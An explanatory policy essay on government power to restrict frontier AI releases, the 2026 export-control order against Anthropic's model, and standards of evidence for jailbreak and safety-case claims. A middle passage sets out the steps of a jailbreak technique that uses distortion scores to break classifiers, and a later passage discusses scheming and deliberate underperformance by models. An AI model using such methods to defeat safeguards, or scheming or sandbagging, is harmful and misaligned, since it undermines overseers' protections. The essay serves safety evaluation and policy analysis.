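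Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to handle this kind of problem. It lets developers volunteer a "covered frontier model" for early government testing, but the agencies had until 1 August to set the classified threshold for that label. So on 12 June there was no threshold to apply to Fable 5, although multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case.

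On paper, the shutdown didn't contradict the executive order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, which leaves older powers such as export control untouched. In practice, export control now reinforces the order's voluntary scheme, which is not very voluntary if the government can shut down a company that stays out of it. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

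The government took a gentler approach with OpenAI later in June. Two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but he agreed to it and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

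The request is evidence that the government's concern about this level of ability was real and extended beyond Anthropic. Asking before release is also much less disruptive, because no customer loses a tool they already rely on. But like the order, the request wasn't based on a published standard, and OpenAI had just seen the government issue an order against a company that hesitated.

The framework the executive order called for was finished in August, but the White House has kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

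There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, because they could show an adversary which abilities American agencies fear most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the rules secret is weaker, because a company can't plan for a threshold it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

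The White House's most recent measure concerns companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

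On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- **By 31 December 2026**, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

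The accord's controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a risk the June order did not address. However, the accord would not have changed what happened to Fable 5, because the auditors report to the company's board and none of the four layers establishes when the government may stop a release.

### The argument about process

Many of the order's critics want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, but calls the June order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

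Others object to the use of export controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that they only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of chips with serial numbers. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it also covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was part of the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the controls conflict with the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad, because foreign customers have less reason to buy models that Washington may "arbitrarily and abruptly remove".

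There are fair arguments for sending the order as a private letter, but they don't justify keeping the reasons from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem and already had Amazon's report. The order's defenders can argue that emergency powers are supposed to be fast. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy department review required for licence applications. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Publishing the reasons at once might also have pointed hackers towards the weakness.

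The government had earlier fought with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which made its motives for the order easier to doubt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. The request to OpenAI and the quick settlement give his account some support. A written finding would have been better evidence than either, because a court or a congressional committee could have checked it.

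The Atlantic Council has published the most detailed proposal for handling such orders differently. CAISI would review the model, and BIS could act only on CAISI's written finding, which would go to congressional committees within 48 hours. The criteria would be public, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop telling the government about problems if their disclosures can trigger a shutdown. That risk applies to outside testers like Amazon as much as to developers.

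Most of the proposal would have helped in June. CAISI could have compared Fable 5 with the weaker models before or soon after the order, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove. But the proposal goes too far in requiring a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", because officials who learned of a truly dangerous jailbreak would have to wait until people were using it. Letting them act on strong evidence of imminent harm would still protect against arbitrary orders.

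## What evidence would support a restriction

The argument over the June order was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what the government would need to show. The four kinds of justification concern different dangers, but the same five questions can test all of them.

| Question | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | A working result, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw, that a second team reproduces | A high score on a test whose answers may have been in the training data |
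| Would anyone do it, or would the model do it unprompted? | Records of criminals trying, or of the model overstepping in real work | A story about what a terrorist might want |
| Do the safeguards fail? | The forbidden help itself, from the version that customers use | The same help from a version with its safeguards off |
| Is the help missing from other tools? | The same request failing on the best available alternatives | A demonstration on one model only |
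| Would the restriction prevent more harm than it causes? | An estimate of how many attackers it would stop and what honest users would lose | Proof that the model is dangerous |

A restriction usually needs a yes to all five questions, though some cases are simpler. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the safeguards will almost certainly fail. If the danger is that the model does things it wasn't asked to do, what other tools offer matters much less, because a model that breaks into computers unprompted causes additional accidents however badly a rival's model behaves.

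What a test can show depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Tests with the safeguards off, such as Zero Energy, show what a model can do but not what a customer could get from it. Tests of the public version may not show the model's full abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score would have been Opus 4.8's.

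Getting past a model's refusal doesn't show that its safeguards as a whole have failed. When a researcher posted a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, and that the separate classifiers still worked. That distinction is fair, provided that someone outside the company also examines the model's output. The quality of the output matters too. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and three are real, the attacker needs an expert to identify the three. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives such a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain.

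Proof that a model is dangerous doesn't show that restricting it would do more good than harm. Suppose a jailbreak adds $12 million a week in expected damage, but two in three attackers would do just as much harm with a rival's model. Recalling the model would then prevent $4 million in damage a week. If its honest users would lose $7 million a week, the recall would do more harm than good. Blocking only the requests that the jailbreak exploits might prevent $3 million in damage a week and cost users $1 million, a net gain of $2 million even though it stops fewer attacks.

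### What a clean test proves

Developers often defend a release by reporting how many attacks their safeguards withstood. As with a conduct test that finds no violations, n failed attacks can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is higher than about 3/n.

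*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind that Anthropic's researchers ran on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that would draw out detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and didn't find one, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/198,000, or roughly 1 in 66,000 attempts. They did find one method that worked on more than five of the eight questions. Counting that as one success, the upper bound for attacks of that kind is about 4.7/198,000, or 1 in 42,000.

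Even one universal jailbreak per 66,000 attempts could be too many for a popular service. Ten million attempts at that rate would produce about 150, and attackers need only one because they can share it.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but determined attackers build on attempts that nearly worked. The participants averaged 114 attempts an hour, so many were presumably small variations on the same idea. If the 198,000 attempts contained only 300 distinct ideas, the upper bound on the chance that a new idea works would be 1%.

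The formula can be badly misleading, as it was for an earlier version of the classifiers. Participants in the same kind of test sent that version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of 1 in 190,000. But experts outside the test did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bound was reasonable for the participants' own methods but provided little evidence about other people's methods.

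Attack methods also improve after a test ends. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its result, AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking. As CNAS explains, an attacker normally learns little from a refusal, because it looks the same whether the attack nearly worked or was far from working. AISI's technique adds random distortion to a batch of forbidden requests, so that some get through, and uses the proportion that get through as a score. The attacker then adjusts the attack text to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortion, until the undistorted requests get through. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

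*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which kept adjusting, while fixed disguises almost never worked.

Developers can learn more from better attackers than from more attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack campaign that breaks 90% of weak safeguards but only 10% of strong ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the safeguards are strong rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would have to produce about 4,400 harmless answers to give equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

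Fixed lists work for common harms, where a few hundred clean answers can be enough, but they are nearly useless for very rare ones. Kaur calculates that if the feared rate of harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000 answers, even 100,000 clean answers could not halve the odds that the model causes harm at that rate rather than at half that rate. Catastrophic answers could easily be that rare.

A high block rate also protects less against repeated tries, as with Astra's refusals. If Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report exactly 99% of the time, an attacker would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting through at least once in ten independent tries, and a 63% chance in a hundred. If the developer bans each account after three blocked requests, the chance per account is only about 3%, so an attacker would need many accounts. Anthropic adds that the answers that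 get through may be too vague to help an attacker. Outside testers could check this by reading them.

### Results that somebody else can check

Reports of successful jailbreaks need checking as carefully as reports of failed ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successes. People who read the answers found that most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that typical pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless answers. If 100 of 10,000 attempts worked, such a scorer would flag 90 of those and 2,970 of the others, so about 3% of the jailbreaks it reported would be real.

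*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar problem by repeating forbidden requests without changing them. This seemed to work 100% of the time when the scorer only looked for refusal phrases, but the success rate was 50% when another AI model judged the answers and about 42% when the researchers read them informally. Changing the test procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

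An attack success rate on its own is poor evidence for a restriction. Testers should also state which version of the model they attacked, which safeguards were on, what tools and how much time they had, how many attempts they made and how they judged success. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell a method that works every time from one that worked once in 500. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's argument that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", and this list would be a reasonable place to start.

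Testers should also send the same requests to other models and include some tasks that weaker models fail. If every task is easy, all the models will look equally dangerous, which was the weakness of the comparison Anthropic published after the June order. It is also useful to compare the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who uses such a jailbreak gets a much less capable model than the one officials may be worried about.

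Finally, a second team should repeat the work, preferably one with no stake in the result. In June, Anthropic was defending its product, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, and the government was defending its order.

### Who should have to prove it

When there is little evidence, a developer won't be able to show that a release is safe, and a government won't be able to show that it is dangerous. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof.

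There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the training records and the usage logs, and earns money from a release that may harm other people. But no test can completely rule out a danger, so a strict official could use this burden to block any release. Some of the necessary tests also don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on severe-risk evaluations and audits for which nobody has worked out the methods.

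Requiring the government to prove that a model is dangerous protects companies and their customers from arbitrary orders. Proving danger is also easier in one respect than proving safety, since a single reproduced attack can be enough. But officials may see a model late and know much less about it than its developer does, so the model may have been on sale for months before they have proof.

Developers increasingly try to meet their burden of proof with a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google's framework calls for at its higher thresholds. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model can't help a novice make a nerve agent", then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing out the reasoning helps developers and outsiders find gaps in it.

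Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't want. The company argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report several problems:

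- Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm".
- Severe harm doesn't always take stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.
- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.
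- Nothing ruled out that the model had deliberately done badly.

The reviewers still praised the safety case as unusually explicit, and they could find these gaps only because Google DeepMind had published its reasoning. It is unclear whether the company used the document to decide whether to release Gemini or only as research. The reviewers' work also took much longer than most release decisions take. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

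Safety engineers have a more basic complaint, which is that AI safety cases mostly come at the end, when the developer has tested a finished model and found nothing wrong (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and engineers there develop them from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. Aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues warn that a late safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

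OpenAI has moved some way towards the engineers' approach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In September it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

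There is also a risk that nobody deciding on a release understands its safety case, especially if AI wrote much of it and the deadline is close. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they don't understand. The researchers designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

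It would be sensible to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the situation. Before a developer releases a model with a dangerous new ability, it should have to make the case that the release is safe enough. Once the model is on sale, a government that wants to withdraw it should have to justify the withdrawal. If the government shows a serious safeguard failure that others can reproduce, the developer should then have to show that it has fixed the problem. Publishing a model's weights deserves a stricter standard because it is irreversible.

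### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, such as a working jailbreak or an intercepted message from a foreign spy, but the rules for using it can be public. De Mooy points out that the US government has for decades published the encryption key lengths that bring a product under export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test tasks secret. De Mooy would also give the developer a written explanation, with only narrow redactions, and an appeal to a different authority.

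Reviewers with security clearances could check the secret evidence. They could run the jailbreak, try it on other models, and announce whether it worked, how many attempts it took and whether the results support the order, all without revealing the technique. They could not test an intelligence report that a customer works for a foreign government in the same way, but they could ask whether a second source confirms it and whether cutting off that one customer would be enough.

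OpenAI's new arrangements with outside assessors offer a useful model. In November it gave four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. He welcomes the programme but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

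Cleared reviewers would need the same right to say publicly that an agency had withheld something important. They would also need some independence, since a reviewer who relies on an agency for both work and clearance may hesitate to contradict it. A court or a congressional committee could choose some of them. But the government now seems to be moving toward less disclosure. De Mooy mentions a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

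### Matching the measure to the evidence

The evidence should be stronger when a measure is more burdensome or harder to undo. For example, suppose the developer of Locksmith, the invented model that finds software flaws and refuses to attack live targets, is also preparing a successor, Locksmith 2.

| Measure | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Patch | A researcher gets Locksmith to write one attack. The developer reproduces it, and a rival's public model writes the same attack when asked. |
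| Trusted access | Two teams reproduce a method that unlocks many kinds of attack, some of them beyond any other public model. Classifiers can't separate these requests from honest security work. |
| Delay | Locksmith 2 may be able to take over a well-defended network by itself, though the tests are inconclusive. Expert teams break its safeguards in two days. |
| Recall | A broad jailbreak is circulating, and it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Patches have failed, and the developer can't block the dangerous abilities separately. |

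A patch requires little evidence because it causes little disruption, although the developer should still check how many legitimate requests the new classifier blocks. Moving Locksmith's riskiest abilities to trusted access takes them away from small companies and independent researchers, so officials should first confirm that a patch would not be enough. Trusted access should come before a recall because it lets approved defenders keep using those abilities.

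The evidence for delay is weaker than the evidence for trusted access in one respect, because nobody has shown that Locksmith 2 can take over a network. Weaker evidence is acceptable here because no hospital or bank relies on an unreleased model. But the delay should have a purpose, such as rebuilding the safeguards until the same expert teams can't break them within a month. If the developer meets that standard, further delay would need a new reason.

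Recall needs the most evidence because it takes the model from everyone at once.

If Locksmith attacked live systems without being asked, trusted access would help little, and the developer would need other measures. One confirmed incident would justify requiring the model to ask permission before risky steps, or cutting its access to outside networks. If incidents continued after the developer had retrained it and limited its access, a recall would be reasonable.

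### Acting before the evidence is in

Officials sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a model before anyone can reproduce a result. Suppose they hear that a new jailbreak gives anyone Locksmith's full abilities. Pausing the model would cost its users $1 million a day. If the report is right, a pause would prevent $20 million a day in damage, so pausing is worthwhile if the report has more than a 5% chance of being right.

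A 5% chance justifies a pause only while somebody finds out more. After three days of testing, the chance might be 1% or 90%, and officials should lift or extend the pause accordingly. The law could make them do this by asking for better evidence at each stage:

- **Up to 72 hours** on one credible report, if officials give the developer the evidence they have, such as the prompts.
- **Up to 14 more days** if a second team reproduces the result and other available models can't do the same.
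- **Up to 30 more days** on a written finding that cleared reviewers have checked. Officials could renew this only with new evidence, as the Atlantic Council also recommends for emergency orders.

Under this timetable, the government would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models by 15 June or let it return.

Last summer, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its own frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later opened a more limited and secure route for running code and assessed each job before letting it resume. A quick, broad pause followed by narrower limits is a good pattern for governments too, although a government's pause also affects people who had no part in the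 problem.

De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit for reviews before release. Once it expires, the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review. But it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because an agency had too few staff to review it in time. The time limit should at least pause while a developer is withholding information the reviewers need. For open weights, the default should probably be to wait until the review is finished.

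De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. Similar figures for urgent pauses would help show whether officials judge reports well. If every report really had a 5% chance of being right, the chance of 20 false alarms in a row would be about 36% (0.95²⁰), so such a run would be unremarkable. The chance of 100 in a row would be only about 0.6%, so that run would suggest that officials were taking weak reports too seriously.
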